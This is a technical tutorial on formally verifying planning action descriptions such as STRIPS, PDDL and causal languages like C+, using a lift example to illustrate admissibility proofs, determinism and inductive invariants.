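# Formal verification of agent action descriptions: proving that a specified transition system matches intended behaviour

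## Action descriptions, transition systems and what there is to prove

An action description is a formal text that lists the actions an agent can take, the conditions under which it can take them, and the changes that follow. Its main use is as input to planners, which are programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from a given starting situation to a goal. *Engineering Knowledge for Automated Planning* (McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati, 2017) lists space exploration, machine tool calibration and urban traffic control among the applications. A planner has no other source of information about what actions do, so if the description is wrong, its plans can fail in practice even when the search is flawless. Formally verifying an action description means proving mathematically that it has the properties its writers intended.

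### Fluents, laws and transitions

Action descriptions are built from fluents, which are facts about the world whose values can change when an agent performs an action, such as whether a door is open or a file exists on a disk. An assignment gives every fluent a value, and n true-or-false fluents allow 2ⁿ assignments, which soon becomes too many to describe an action's effect on each one separately. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, give the example of ten light bulbs, which have 1,024 configurations, although flipping one switch changes only one bulb. To describe the flip, it is enough to write an effect law, which states what an action changes, possibly under a condition. Inertia, the rule that a fluent keeps its value unless something causes it to change, covers the other nine bulbs.

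Inertia, the assumption that facts stay the same unless something changes them, was hard to formalise in logic. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty, known as the frame problem, in 1969, but Raymond Reiter did not publish a satisfactory solution until 1991. Some formalisations proposed in between failed on very small stories. In the best-known failure, someone loads a gun, waits and shoots, and the logic could not rule out that the gun had become unloaded during the wait.

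A precondition is a condition that must hold before an agent can perform an action: deleting a file requires that the file exist. A static law holds within every single state, whatever action came before. "In a lit room one can read" is a static law, and it spares the author from adding "one can now read" to every action that might turn on a light. An assignment that satisfies all the static laws is an admissible state. (Some causal languages also require that the laws explain the values in it.)

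Together these laws define a transition system. Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *Action Languages* (1998), define it as a set of states, a function that gives the value of each fluent in each state, and a set of triples (s, a, s′) for which performing action a in state s can lead to state s′. One can draw this as a graph, with states as nodes and triples as arrows labelled with their actions. An action is executable in s if at least one arrow with its label leaves s, and deterministic there if at most one does. A state is reachable if some path of arrows leads to it from the initial state, and an invariant is a property true in every reachable state.

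Formalisms differ in how they get from the laws to the arrows. STRIPS, a planner from 1971 whose name now also stands for its notation, gives each action a precondition and a list of effects. If s is the set of facts true beforehand, the next state is

s′ = (s \ deleted facts) ∪ added facts.

An action changes exactly what its effects specify and leaves everything else unchanged. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, has been the standard input language of planners since 1998. It keeps this rule at its core and adds types, conditional effects, numbers and durations. The rule does not require the resulting state s′ to be sensible. Basic STRIPS cannot express static laws, and McCluskey and colleagues complain that PDDL has few built-in constructs for state invariants. Much of an author's knowledge about which states are acceptable therefore stays implicit or goes into some other formalism.

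Causal action languages such as B and C, which Gelfond and Lifschitz define alongside STRIPS, require every next state to satisfy the static laws. These laws can produce changes beyond those specified in the action's effect laws. If no next state satisfies all the laws, the action cannot be performed.

### A lift with three fluents

A small lift shows most of what can go right and wrong in an action description. Its description has the fluents doorOpen, moving and atFloor, and four actions.

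| Action | Precondition | Effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| start | door closed, lift still | moving becomes true, atFloor false |
| arrive | lift moving | moving becomes false, atFloor true |
| open | lift still | doorOpen becomes true |
| close | door open | doorOpen becomes false |

In PDDL the third of these takes four lines:

```
(:action open
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (not (moving))
  :effect (doorOpen))
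```

Initially the lift stands still at a floor with its door closed. Its designers want the state constraint R, that the door is never open while the lift is moving, and the property P, that an open door implies atFloor. Neither appears in the four actions, but the designers hope that both follow from them.

Three fluents allow eight assignments:

| doorOpen | moving | atFloor | R | P | Reachable |
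| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | yes | holds | holds | yes (initial) |
| no | yes | no | holds | holds | yes |
| yes | no | yes | holds | holds | yes |
| no | no | no | holds | holds | no |
| no | yes | yes | holds | holds | no |
| yes | no | no | holds | fails | no |
| yes | yes | yes | fails | holds | no |
| yes | yes | no | fails | fails | no |

Six of the eight assignments satisfy R, and only three are reachable. In the initial state, the lift is closed and at its floor. From there, "start" leads to the closed lift moving between floors, and the only arrow out of that state is "arrive", which leads back. From the initial state, "open" leads to the open lift at its floor. There "close" leads back, and a second "open" changes nothing, so the graph has a loop. The reachable graph therefore has three states and five arrows. Over all eight assignments the four actions give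 14 arrows, but the other nine start in unreachable states. R and P hold in all three reachable states, so both are invariants.

If we delete the precondition line from "open", the text is still valid PDDL and any planner will accept it. But "open" is now executable while the lift is moving, and because effects apply as written, the lift can then be moving between floors with its door open. This adds a fourth state to the reachable graph, shown in the last row of the table, in which R and P both fail.

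The same omission has a different effect in a causal language, and that effect depends on how the author has written R. Suppose the author uses language B and includes the static law "moving is false if doorOpen". Opening the door of the moving lift then stops it between floors, so R holds but P fails. If the static law is instead "doorOpen is false if moving", there is no valid next state, so "open" cannot be performed while the lift is moving. The outcomes differ even though the two laws rule out the same assignments. A static law therefore protects R from a forgotten precondition, but it may do so in a way the author did not expect. It does not protect properties that nobody wrote down as laws.

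### Why a planner needs a correct description

Suppose the lift is moving and the goal is an open door. The shortest plan is "arrive", then "open" under the correct description, but just "open" under the faulty one. A planner that minimises the number of steps will therefore return the wrong plan when given the faulty description. A tester who starts with the lift stopped at its floor will miss the error, because both descriptions then give the same one-step plan.

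The same kind of mistake appears in a toy model of a planetary rover, which Havelund, Groce and colleagues use in *Automated Testing of Planning Models* to demonstrate a tool from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The rover drills, stores its results in a data buffer, uplinks them to a spacecraft and recharges its battery. Havelund and colleagues asked Spin, a model checker (a program that exhaustively explores a system's states), for any execution that ends in an uplink. Spin returned one in which the rover uplinks before it has drilled anything, because the uplink activity lacked the condition that the buffer be full.

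After they added the condition, Spin found no plan. The battery started at 75 units and could not fall below 10. Drilling used 70 units, the uplink used 30, and one recharge restored 25, so doing all three would have left the battery at 0. Without the condition, the shortage had not appeared because the battery had enough charge for an uplink without drilling. With a starting charge of 85 and a capacity of 110, Spin produced the intended sequence of drilling, recharging and then uplinking.

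Real models are far larger. The one for the Earth Observer 1 satellite, which the Aspen planner commanded in orbit, had well over 100 activities and a changing set of goals. Engineers can read through a fixed command sequence before they send it, but a planner composes a new sequence for each situation. Havelund and colleagues report that testers usually inspect around 100 generated plans by hand. The testers do not know in advance which part of the graph the planner will use. Aspen follows heuristics and explores as little as it can on each run, but it could visit any part of the graph.

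Shrinah and Eder (2018) point out in *Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties* that a path to a bad state matters to a planner only if it is part of a plan that achieves the goal. In their example, starting a microwave oven with the door open leads to an error state, and a model checker looking for error states will report that path. A planner whose goal is heat never takes it, because the path does not lead to heat. The plan that achieves the goal closes the door first.

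Whether the lift's fault appears in a plan depends on the goal. If the lift is moving and the goal is merely to be at a floor, "arrive" is enough, and a planner that avoids superfluous steps will not return a plan that also opens the door on the way. If the goal is to be at a floor with the door open, "open, arrive" is as short as "arrive, open", and the planner may return either. Shrinah and Eder therefore include the goal in the verification problem, so that designers do not overly restrict a model to remove errors no planner would encounter. They acknowledge that the result then covers only a single planning problem, with one initial state and one goal. That seems acceptable for a mission whose goals are fixed. If an agent will reuse the description with goals nobody has thought of yet, the property should be proved for every reachable state.

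Plan checkers can catch bad plans after they are produced, but they test a plan only against the description they are given. VAL, a widely used checker for PDDL, steps through a plan, tests each precondition against the current state and finally tests the goal. If such a checker is given the faulty lift description, a state in which the lift is moving, and the plan "open", it accepts the plan because the precondition is empty and the goal holds at the end, although the plan is wrong for the real lift. Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick (2020), in *Proof-Carrying Plans*, warn that verifying only the description or only the plan leaves room for errors, and *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the guarantees of planners and validators conditional on a correct specification. PDDL written by a language model may not meet that condition. On one benchmark,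 according to Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations were semantically correct.

### What one can prove, and what one has to ask people

"The description is correct" is too vague to prove, so it has to be broken into claims about the transition system. Researchers have settled on several such claims, and checking each would catch different errors.

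The most basic property to prove is that every transition joins admissible states, meaning states that the static laws allow. For a causal language, this can be a theorem about the language that covers every description written in it. In PDDL, effects apply as written, so the property needs a separate proof for each description. A closely related property is that the actions preserve a constraint kept separate from the description, as R and P are for the lift. This is usually proved by induction over the actions.

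A description can preserve its constraints and still be useless. If "arrive" is deleted from the lift description, the lift starts once and then moves forever, with no action executable. The reachable states are the same three as before, and R and P remain true in all of them. Verification therefore also needs a different sort of claim, that goals stay reachable. For the lift, this means that from every reachable state, some sequence of actions leads to an open door at a floor. The original description has this property, but deleting "arrive" removes it.

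The effect laws in a description can also combine to imply a static law that nobody wrote, as Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe. Suppose that "open" is always executable, that it leaves the door closed if the lift is moving, and that it leaves the door open if the lift is at a floor. Each law looks harmless, but together they imply that the lift can never be moving and at a floor at the same time, because "open" would then have to leave the door both open and closed. An author who wanted to model a lift passing a floor would lose the state needed for it without receiving an error message. One can prove that a description has no unintended consequences of this kind.

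Finally, one can prove that two descriptions agree, for instance an original and a version rewritten for speed. This requires first defining what "agree" means. *D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) defines two PDDL domain models as functionally equivalent if they can be used to solve the same set of problems, whatever objects those problems contain.

All of these are verification because they compare one formal object with another. Validation checks that the formal description expresses what people meant. *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) uses an old engineering formula for the difference, in which validation concerns "building the right system" and verification "building the system right". Names in this field don't reliably follow this distinction. VAL is short for "validator", but it does verification in this sense,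 since it compares a plan with a formal description.

McCluskey and colleagues use interpretation to distinguish consistency from accuracy. A description is consistent if some interpretation makes all its assertions true, and a program can look for violations of consistency without any knowledge of the domain. A description is accurate if its assertions are true when its symbols are interpreted as the things in the requirements. If the requirements are themselves formal, it may be possible to prove accuracy, although somebody still has to judge whether they are the right requirements. If they exist as diagrams, documents or an expert's memory, accuracy is checked informally.

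The lift description has a gap of this sort. In all three reachable states the lift is either moving or at a floor, so the description omits a lift stopped between floors, as happens when the power fails. Every proof about R and P still holds, as does the proof that the doors can always be opened at a floor. The omission may be a sensible simplification for a program that dispatches lifts on an ordinary day, but not for one that plans how to free trapped passengers, because that is the situation it has to handle. The transition system is the same in both cases, so someone who knows what the description is for has to judge whether the omission matters.

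## Why transitions in causal action languages end in admissible states

In a causal action language, every transition ends in an admissible state, whatever the description. This theorem follows from how such languages define a transition. The definition comes from a small logic that McCain and Turner called causal theories in *Causal Theories of Action and Change* (1997).

McCain and Turner were unhappy with state constraints, such as the lift's R (the door is never open while the lift is moving). A constraint rules out certain states but contains no information about causes. If somebody tries to open the door of a moving lift, R alone does not determine whether the lift stops or the door stays shut. Causal theories therefore distinguish being true from having a cause.

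### Rules, reducts and explanations

A causal theory is a set of rules of the form F ⇐ G, where the head F and the body G are formulas. Such a rule means that if G holds, then F has a cause. Sergot and Craven point out in *Logical Properties of Nonmonotonic Causal Theories and the Action Language C+* that the rule does not mean that G is that cause.

An interpretation I assigns true or false to every atom. To test whether a theory T explains I, collect the heads of all the rules whose bodies are true in I. This set is the reduct of T at I:

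T^I = {F : the rule F ⇐ G is in T, and I satisfies G}

T explains I if I is the only interpretation that satisfies every formula in the reduct T^I. T does not explain I if some formula in the reduct is false in I, since something then has a cause but is not true. T also fails to explain I if other interpretations satisfy the reduct too, because then the causes do not determine everything that is true in I.

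Sergot and Craven illustrate this with the three rules p ⇐ q, q ⇐ q and ¬q ⇐ ¬q:

| Interpretation | Reduct | What satisfies the reduct | Explained? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p, q | p, q | only this interpretation | yes |
| p, ¬q | ¬q | two interpretations | no |
| ¬p, q | p, q | only a different interpretation | no |
| ¬p, ¬q | ¬q | two interpretations | no |

In the last row, nothing causes p to be false. If we add the rule ¬p ⇐ ¬p, that row's reduct becomes {¬p, ¬q}, and the theory explains two interpretations instead of one. The logic is called nonmonotonic because adding a rule can add a model in this way, whereas an extra premise in classical logic can only remove models.

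A causal rule such as q ⇐ q gives q a cause whenever q is true, so q needs no other support, whereas the ordinary implication "if q then q" is trivially true and adds nothing. Inertia relies on facts being able to support themselves in this way, which also allows a kind of bug described below.

### How the laws define a step

*Reconfigurable Action Theories* (Ji, 2026) gives a compact version of the definition. The paper is mainly about descriptions that change while an agent runs, but the definition starts from fixed descriptions. It covers a fragment of the language C+ in which one action happens at a time and every head is either a literal (a fluent or its negation) or ⊥ (the formula that is always false).

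The fragment has basic fluents, which persist by inertia, and defined fluents, which have no inertia and must get their values from static laws in every state. In Ji's running example, a basic fluent represents whether the harness, the software that runs the agent, has registered a tool. A defined fluent represents whether the tool is ready. It is true when the tool is registered and the task is unfinished, so the tool stops being ready when the task ends. All three of the lift's fluents are basic.

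Admissibility needs a causal theory of its own. For a state s, the state theory contains

- a fact ℓ ⇐ ⊤ for every basic literal ℓ true in s (⊤ is always true, so ℓ has a cause unconditionally), and
- a rule h ⇐ ψ for every static law "h is caused if ψ".

The state s is admissible if this theory explains it. We take the values of the basic fluents as given, and the static laws must account for all other values without contradicting the given ones. If a description has no defined fluents, s is admissible exactly when it satisfies the static laws.

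For an action a in an admissible state s, the step theory has three groups of rules, and it is about the state after the action:

1. h ⇐ ψ for every static law.
2. ℓ ⇐ ψ for every effect law of a whose condition on the old state holds in s. The formula ψ is an optional further condition on the new state.
3. ℓ ⇐ ℓ for every basic literal ℓ true in s. These are the inertia rules.

There is a transition from s to s′ labelled a if no precondition forbids a in s and the step theory explains s′.

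When "arrive" occurs in the moving lift, the effect laws supply ¬moving and atFloor. The door was closed, so there is also an inertia rule ¬doorOpen ⇐ ¬doorOpen. For the state in which the lift is still, at a floor and closed, the reduct is {¬moving, atFloor, ¬doorOpen}, which only that state satisfies. The theory also contains the inertia rule moving ⇐ moving, but this rule adds nothing to the reduct because its body is false in the new state. Inertia can support only unchanged values, so a changed value needs another cause.

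### The theorem and its proof

The claim is that if the step theory for a in s explains s′, then s′ is admissible.

When every head is a literal or ⊥, the reduct contains only literals and possibly ⊥. The proof starts from this fact. If s′ satisfies the reduct but some atom has no literal in it, flipping that atom's value in s′ gives a second model. If the reduct contains ⊥ or a literal false in s′, then s′ does not satisfy it. So s′ is the only model of the reduct exactly when the reduct is the set of all literals true in s′.

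Each literal of s′ is either basic or defined. Effect laws and inertia rules have only basic literals as heads, so every defined literal in the reduct must come from a static law whose body is true in s′.

Finally, we replace all the causes of the basic literals with plain facts, which turns the step theory into the state theory of s′. The reduct of this theory at s′ contains the basic literals, because they are now facts, and the defined literals, because the same static laws still produce them. It contains nothing else, because every static law whose body is true in s′ already had its head in the old reduct. The two reducts are the same set and have the same unique model, so s′ is admissible.

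The argument shrinks to one line in the notation of Artikis (2010), in *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems*. Write Static(s′) for the heads of the static laws that apply in s′, Dynamic for the heads that the effect and inertia rules supply, and Basic(s′) for the basic literals true in s′. Then

s′ = Static(s′) ∪ Dynamic ⊆ Static(s′) ∪ Basic(s′) ⊆ s′,

so all of these sets are equal. The equality s′ = Static(s′) ∪ Basic(s′) is the definition of an admissible state.

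The first inclusion needs every head in Dynamic to be basic, because it can fail when an effect law sets a defined fluent. Suppose, leaving R aside, that the lift has a defined fluent "boardable" with two static laws: it is true if the door is open and the lift is at a floor, and false if the door is closed. Neither law applies when the door is open between floors, so no such state is admissible, whatever the value of boardable. If we drop the precondition of "open" and add the effect law "open causes boardable", then opening the door in the moving lift leads to a state where the effect laws supply doorOpen and boardable, and inertia supplies moving and ¬atFloor. The step theory explains this state, but the state theory does not, because no static law supports boardable there.

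C+ bans such laws in its syntax, and so does BC+, a later language defined by Babb and Lee (2025) in *Action Language BC+*. They prove a slightly stronger form of the theorem for BC+, in which both ends of every transition are states. Ji's definition requires the source to be admissible, but in BC+ this has to be proved, and the proof again depends on the two kinds of fluent. The translation into logic lets basic fluents take any value at time 0, but not defined ones. Babb and Lee give the example of a defined fluent for whether a block has something on top of it. If it could also take any initial value, that value could contradict where the blocks are.

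If the initial state is admissible, the theorem applies to each step in turn, so every reachable state is admissible. This holds for every description, even a bad one, so its author doesn't need to prove it.

### The lift with a missing precondition

The faulty lift, in which "open" has lost its precondition, starts out moving between floors with its door closed. The step theory shows why the outcome depends on how the author has written R.

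One way is as a static constraint, "⊥ is caused if doorOpen and moving". Another is as a causal law, "¬moving is caused if doorOpen". Both allow the same six states. The step theories for "open" share these rules:

```
doorOpen   ⇐ ⊤            (effect of "open")
¬doorOpen  ⇐ ¬doorOpen    (inertia)
moving     ⇐ moving       (inertia)
¬atFloor   ⇐ ¬atFloor     (inertia)
```

The first rule always puts doorOpen into the reduct, so no state with a closed door can be the result. Nothing can cause atFloor either. That leaves two candidates:

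| Candidate next state | Reduct with the constraint | Reduct with the causal law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| doorOpen, moving, ¬atFloor | doorOpen, moving, ¬atFloor, ⊥ | doorOpen, moving, ¬moving, ¬atFloor |
| doorOpen, ¬moving, ¬atFloor | doorOpen, ¬atFloor | doorOpen, ¬moving, ¬atFloor |

With the constraint, both candidates fail. The first reduct contains ⊥, and the second does not determine whether the lift is moving, because a constraint never causes anything. There is no successor, so "open" cannot be performed in the moving lift, although no precondition forbids it. Blocking the action corrects the author's mistake here, because a planner will have to choose "arrive" first.

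With the causal law, the second candidate passes. Opening the door stops the lift between floors. This state satisfies R and is admissible, but it violates P, the property that an open door implies atFloor. The theorem holds even though the description is wrong. A check for dead ends would not find the fault, because "close", "start" and "arrive" bring the lift to a floor again. To rule out this state, the designers have to specify P separately and prove it, or add it to the description as another law.

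The tools do the same calculation in ordinary propositional logic. Giunchiglia, Lee and colleagues show in *Causal Laws and Multi-Valued Fluents* that if all heads are atoms or ⊥, one can set each atom equivalent to the disjunction of the bodies of its rules. (For a true-or-false fluent, its negation counts as an atom here.) The solutions of these equivalences are exactly the interpretations that the theory explains. With the causal law, the lift's equations include doorOpen ≡ ⊤ and ¬moving ≡ doorOpen, so the lift must be still. With the constraint, no rule has the head ¬moving, which gives ¬moving ≡ ⊥. The lift must then be moving with its door open, which the constraint forbids, so the equations have no solution.

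### Indirect effects and implicit blocking

Stopping the lift is an indirect effect of opening the door, because a static law produces it and no effect law mentions it. The standard small example is a suitcase with two latches that springs open when both are up. Gelfond and Lifschitz describe it with effect laws for toggling each latch and one static law, "open if both latches are up". If only the second latch is up, toggling the first also opens the suitcase. Without the static law, whoever writes the description would have to work out when toggling each latch opens the suitcase.

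A static law can also block actions implicitly, and sometimes the author wants this. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe boxes that can move between locations, with the constraint that no two boxes are ever in the same place. This constraint implicitly prevents two boxes from moving to the same location at once, and it lets a box move to an occupied location only if the box already there moves away in the same step. With two boxes and three locations there are six states, and a single step, which may move both boxes, can lead from any state to any other.

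In an example by Sergot and Craven, winning the lottery makes a person rich, losing one's wallet makes one not rich, rich people are happy, and the dead are neither rich nor happy. Sergot and Craven first write the condition on the dead as two causal laws, "¬rich if ¬alive" and "¬happy if ¬alive". Under these laws, dying indirectly makes a person neither rich nor happy.

Replacing those laws with constraints that forbid dead rich people and dead happy people leaves the same four states but removes some transitions. Dying now causes only ¬alive, and nothing causes ¬happy, so happy people cannot die. Sergot and Craven similarly derive that a rich person cannot die "unless he simultaneously loses his wallet". Adding ¬rich and ¬happy as direct effects of death restores the missing transitions, but then the author must anticipate every consequence of death, which static laws were supposed to make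 unnecessary.

Causal laws do not prevent all unwanted blocking, though. Even the original version makes it impossible to win the lottery and die at the same moment, because winning causes rich while death, through the static law, causes ¬rich. Sergot and Craven did not intend this, so they changed the law to let winning make a person rich only if the person does not die. As a side effect, a person can now win the lottery and lose their wallet at the same moment, which was impossible before, but only if they also die at that moment.

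All these versions satisfy the admissibility theorem, which constrains where transitions end but does not guarantee that a transition exists. Ji shows that a program can check a proposed transition in polynomial time, but that deciding whether an action has any successor is NP-complete, so no known method decides this quickly in every case.

### When there is at most one successor

The theorem also does not guarantee a single successor. Suppose the lift's cabin has a lamp and a fan on one circuit, described by the static laws "lamp is caused if fan" and "fan is caused if lamp". If both are off and nobody does anything, they may stay off by inertia. The state with both on is also a possible successor, because the two laws put lamp and fan into its reduct, and only that state satisfies the reduct. The lamp and the fan may therefore come on without any action, each causing the other.

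*The Common Core of Action Languages B and C* uses this pair of laws, with p and q for the lamp and the fan, to show that B and C differ. The extra transition exists in C but not in B, because B treats a static law as a rule of inference that has to start from facts already established. An author working in C can avoid the problem by writing one law, "lamp ↔ fan is caused", which requires the two values to be equal without giving either of them a cause.

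In both languages, some descriptions allow several successor states for the same state and action. For example, a power failure might turn on emergency lamp 1 if lamp 2 is off, and lamp 2 if lamp 1 is off. If both are off beforehand, either may come on. This may be a fair model of an installation with unspecified wiring, or it may be a mistake.

In both examples, laws depend on each other in a circle. Ji proves that if there is no such circle, an action has at most one successor. For a fixed description, this means that the fluents can be listed as f₁, …, fₘ so that any static law or applicable effect law with a literal of fᵢ as its head mentions only earlier fluents in its conditions on the new state. Constraints with head ⊥ are exempt because they can only remove candidates, and conditions on the old state are exempt because that state is already known.

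To see why this is enough, suppose the same action leads from s to two different states, and let fⱼ be the first fluent in the list on which they differ. The two states agree on all earlier fluents. The static and effect laws for fⱼ therefore have the same conditions satisfied in both, and contribute the same literals of fⱼ to both reducts. There are three cases:

- They contribute both fⱼ and ¬fⱼ. Then neither reduct has a model, and neither state is a successor.
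- They contribute one literal. Then both states must contain it, so they agree on fⱼ.
- They contribute nothing. If fⱼ is a defined fluent, it has no cause and neither state is a successor. If fⱼ is basic, only inertia can support it, and both states keep its value from s.

In every case the supposed difference at fⱼ is impossible, so there cannot be two successors.

Ji's own proof constructs the successor, so it is also useful as a procedure. The procedure goes through the list and gives each fluent the value its laws cause, or its old value if they cause none. It stops if a fluent has contradictory causes or a defined fluent has no cause. Otherwise, it checks the constraints at the end. The result is either the only successor or a proof that there is none.

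For the faulty lift with the law "¬moving if doorOpen", the order doorOpen, moving, atFloor works. "Open" makes doorOpen true, the static law then makes moving false, and atFloor keeps its old value, false. If the law is "¬doorOpen if moving" instead, moving has to come first. It stays true by inertia, so the law causes doorOpen to be false while "Open" causes it to be true, and the procedure stops without a successor. If the author includes both laws, no suitable order exists, yet every action still has at most one successor. A suitable order is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a unique result when a successor exists, so a circle among the laws is worth checking but is not necessarily an error.

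### From A to BC+

Admissibility means slightly different things in different action languages, because they define states differently.

| Language | What it can express | Which assignments are states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | direct effects, possibly conditional | all of them |
| B | adds indirect effects and recursive definitions; every fluent has inertia | those closed under the static laws |
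| C | indirect effects, defaults, concurrent and nondeterministic actions; inertia is optional | those that satisfy the static laws read as implications |
| C+ | adds fluents with many values, attributes of actions and defined fluents | those in which the static laws also explain the defined fluents |
| BC | recursive definitions as in B, defaults as in C+ | stable models of the static laws, with the basic values left free |
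| BC+ | adds the modern constructs of answer set programming, and recovers the action attributes that BC lacks | stable models, as in BC |

Gelfond and Lifschitz proposed A in 1993. It has no static laws, so every assignment counts as a state and the theorem is trivially true. Every action in A is deterministic. B, which they defined in 1998, adds static laws. Its next states are the solutions of

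s′ = Cn(E ∪ (s ∩ s′)),

where E is the set of direct effects, s ∩ s′ is the set of facts that inertia preserves, and Cn adds everything that follows by the static laws. The right-hand side is closed under the static laws by construction, so s′ must be a state.

C, which Giunchiglia and Lifschitz introduced in the same year, uses causal explanation instead. Admissibility is also immediate in C, because any static law that applies in s′ has its head in the reduct, and s′ must satisfy the reduct. Whoever writes the description must declare inertia where it is wanted and can leave it out elsewhere. Lifschitz and Turner's *Representing Transition Systems by Logic Programs* describes a spring-loaded door with the default "closed" and the effect law "opening the door makes it not closed". If nobody opens the door, it shuts by itself. Such cases are awkward to describe in B because all its fluents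 have inertia. Babb and Lee mention another example, the water level in a leaking container.

The drawback is that C can misinterpret recursive definitions, because it allows facts to support each other in a circle, as the lamp and the fan did. For example, a natural definition of a tower of blocks is that a block belongs to it if it stands on the table or on another block that belongs to it. B handles this definition correctly, but C may not. The choice between the two languages matters less for descriptions without such circles. Gelfond and Lifschitz prove that a B description with acyclic static laws can be translated into C by rewriting its laws and adding inertia for every fluent, without changing the transition system.

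The first version of C+, in an earlier paper by Giunchiglia and colleagues, counted every assignment that satisfies the static laws as a state. *Nonmonotonic causal theories* (Giunchiglia et al., 2004) presents a fuller version that separates basic fluents from defined ones, which it calls "simple" and "statically determined". From that version on, satisfying the static laws is not enough to make an assignment a state, so the theorem needs the proof given above.

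BC (2013) and BC+ (from a 2015 conference paper) replace causal explanation with the stable models of answer set programming. A stable model is a smallest set of atoms that satisfies its own reduct, so a fact cannot hold just because it supports itself. The rule "p if p", which makes p true by default in a causal theory, therefore has no effect in an answer set program. Stable models let both languages express recursive definitions, as B does, and they express defaults and inertia with an explicit construct that permits a value without forcing it.

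*Cplus2ASP* computes C+ by translating it into answer set programming. The translation is faithful for definite descriptions, in which every head is a single atom or ⊥. The tool also accepts other descriptions, but its results then do not match the semantics of C+. A property proved of the transition system that C+ assigns to such a description may therefore not hold in the system the solver searches.

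## Proving by induction that actions preserve a constraint

In a causal action language, every transition ends in an admissible state. STRIPS and PDDL don't guarantee this, because they apply an action's effects as written. Foo, Peppas and Zhang give an example in *Action Invariants and System Constraints in STRIPS*, using the blocks world, a toy domain in which an agent stacks blocks. The agent moves block d from block f to the table. The action should add "d is on the table" and "f is clear", and delete "d is on f". If the author forgets the deletion, d ends up both on the table and on f, and f counts as clear even though d is on it. A planner will continue from this state as if it were valid.

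Each PDDL description therefore needs its own proof by induction.

### The obligations

Let I be the property to prove, Init a formula that describes the initial state, and pre(a) the precondition of action a. The proof has one obligation for the initial state and one for each action:

Init → I

I ∧ pre(a) → I[a]

The formula I[a] is true in the state before action a exactly when I will be true after a. If all the obligations hold, I is true at the start and every action keeps it true, so it is true in every reachable state. A property that meets all the obligations is called an inductive invariant.

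One gets I[a] by substitution. Each fluent in I gives way to its value after the action, which is "true" if a adds it, "false" if a deletes it, and the fluent itself otherwise. For conditional effects, let γ⁺ be the condition under which a makes f true and γ⁻ the condition under which a makes it false. Then the replacement for f is

γ⁺ ∨ (f ∧ ¬γ⁻).

Planning researchers call this substitution regression. In program verification, I[a] is the weakest precondition of a for I, meaning the least demanding condition on the old state that guarantees I in the new one. It differs from pre(a), which is the precondition written in the action description. If an action has several possible outcomes, its weakest precondition requires all of them to satisfy I.

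The original STRIPS project already used this idea. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, recall that their robot Shakey often ended up in a different state from the one its planner predicted. Their monitoring program regressed the goal and the later preconditions through the plan to find what had to be true after each step for the remaining steps to succeed.

Regression also works for numbers. *Automatic Verification of Linear Integer Planning Programs via Forgetting in LIAUPF* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tower of blocks by the number n of blocks above a certain block y. The action that removes one of these blocks requires n > 0 and replaces n by n − 1. Regressing n ≥ 0 through this action gives n − 1 ≥ 0, which for whole numbers is the same as n > 0. This is the action's precondition, so a single proof shows that the action never makes n negative, whatever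 the tower's height.

### The lift needs a second property

The lift's designers want R, that the door is never open while the lift is moving, and P, that an open door implies atFloor. A candidate helper property Q is that the lift is moving or at a floor. Regressing all three through the four actions gives:

| Action | Precondition | R regressed | P regressed | Q regressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
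| start | ¬doorOpen ∧ ¬moving | ¬doorOpen | ¬doorOpen | true |
| arrive | moving | true | true | true |
| open | ¬moving | ¬moving | atFloor | moving ∨ atFloor |
| close | doorOpen | true | true | moving ∨ atFloor |

R is inductive by itself, since every entry in its column is either true or follows from the precondition in the same row. P gets through "start", "arrive" and "close" in the same way. For "open", however, the obligation is

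P ∧ ¬moving → atFloor,

and this fails in exactly one assignment, in which the lift is still, closed and not at a floor. P holds there because the door is closed, "open" is executable because the lift is still, and afterwards the door is open between floors.

The lift can never get into that state, and P holds in all three reachable states. The induction still fails because P alone does not imply that a stationary lift is at a floor. Q does imply this. Q is true initially, "start" and "arrive" make it true regardless of the previous state, and "open" and "close" do not change its fluents. With Q as an extra assumption, the obligation for "open" becomes P ∧ Q ∧ ¬moving → atFloor, which holds because atFloor follows from Q and ¬moving. P and Q together are therefore inductive, although P alone is not. Adding Q in this way is called strengthening the invariant.

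P ∧ Q holds in five of the eight assignments, two of which are unreachable. In those two, the lift is both moving and at a floor, with the door closed in one and open in the other. They don't invalidate the proof of P, because an inductive invariant may include unreachable states as long as no transition leads from a state that satisfies it to one that doesn't.

If a property is true in every reachable state, some strengthening of it can be proved by induction, because no action leads out of the set of reachable states. With finitely many fluents, some formula describes that set exactly. That formula may be far too long to write down or check, so the skill lies in finding a short one that still proves the property.

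### Reading a counterexample

To test an obligation, a solver looks for a state in which I and pre(a) are true and I[a] is false. If it finds one, it returns that state and the action but no path from the initial state, so the modeller has to work out whether the agent can reach that state.

In the faulty lift, where "open" is missing its precondition, the obligation for R becomes R → ¬moving. This fails when the lift is closed and moving between floors, a state reachable from the initial state by one "start". Strengthening R cannot make the proof succeed, because any invariant has to include that state, so the description has to change.

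For the correct lift, the counterexample to P is unreachable, and the modeller can either add Q to the invariant or add atFloor to the precondition of "open". The second change makes P inductive by itself. Either way the reachable graph keeps its three states and five arrows, but the proofs cover different starting states. PDDL keeps the initial state in a separate problem file, so someone may later write a file in which the lift starts stationary between floors. Q is false in that state, so the first proof no longer applies, and "open" immediately violates P. With the extra precondition, P always holds as long as it holds in the starting state.

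The same counterexample also points to a situation that the model omits, in which a power failure stops the lift between floors. Suppose the author adds an action "powerCut", which requires moving and makes moving false. Regressing Q through powerCut gives atFloor, which does not follow from Q and moving, so Q is no longer inductive. Q also no longer holds in every reachable state, because the plan "start, powerCut, open" ends with the door open between floors. The proof of P depended on the assumption that a moving lift always reaches a floor.

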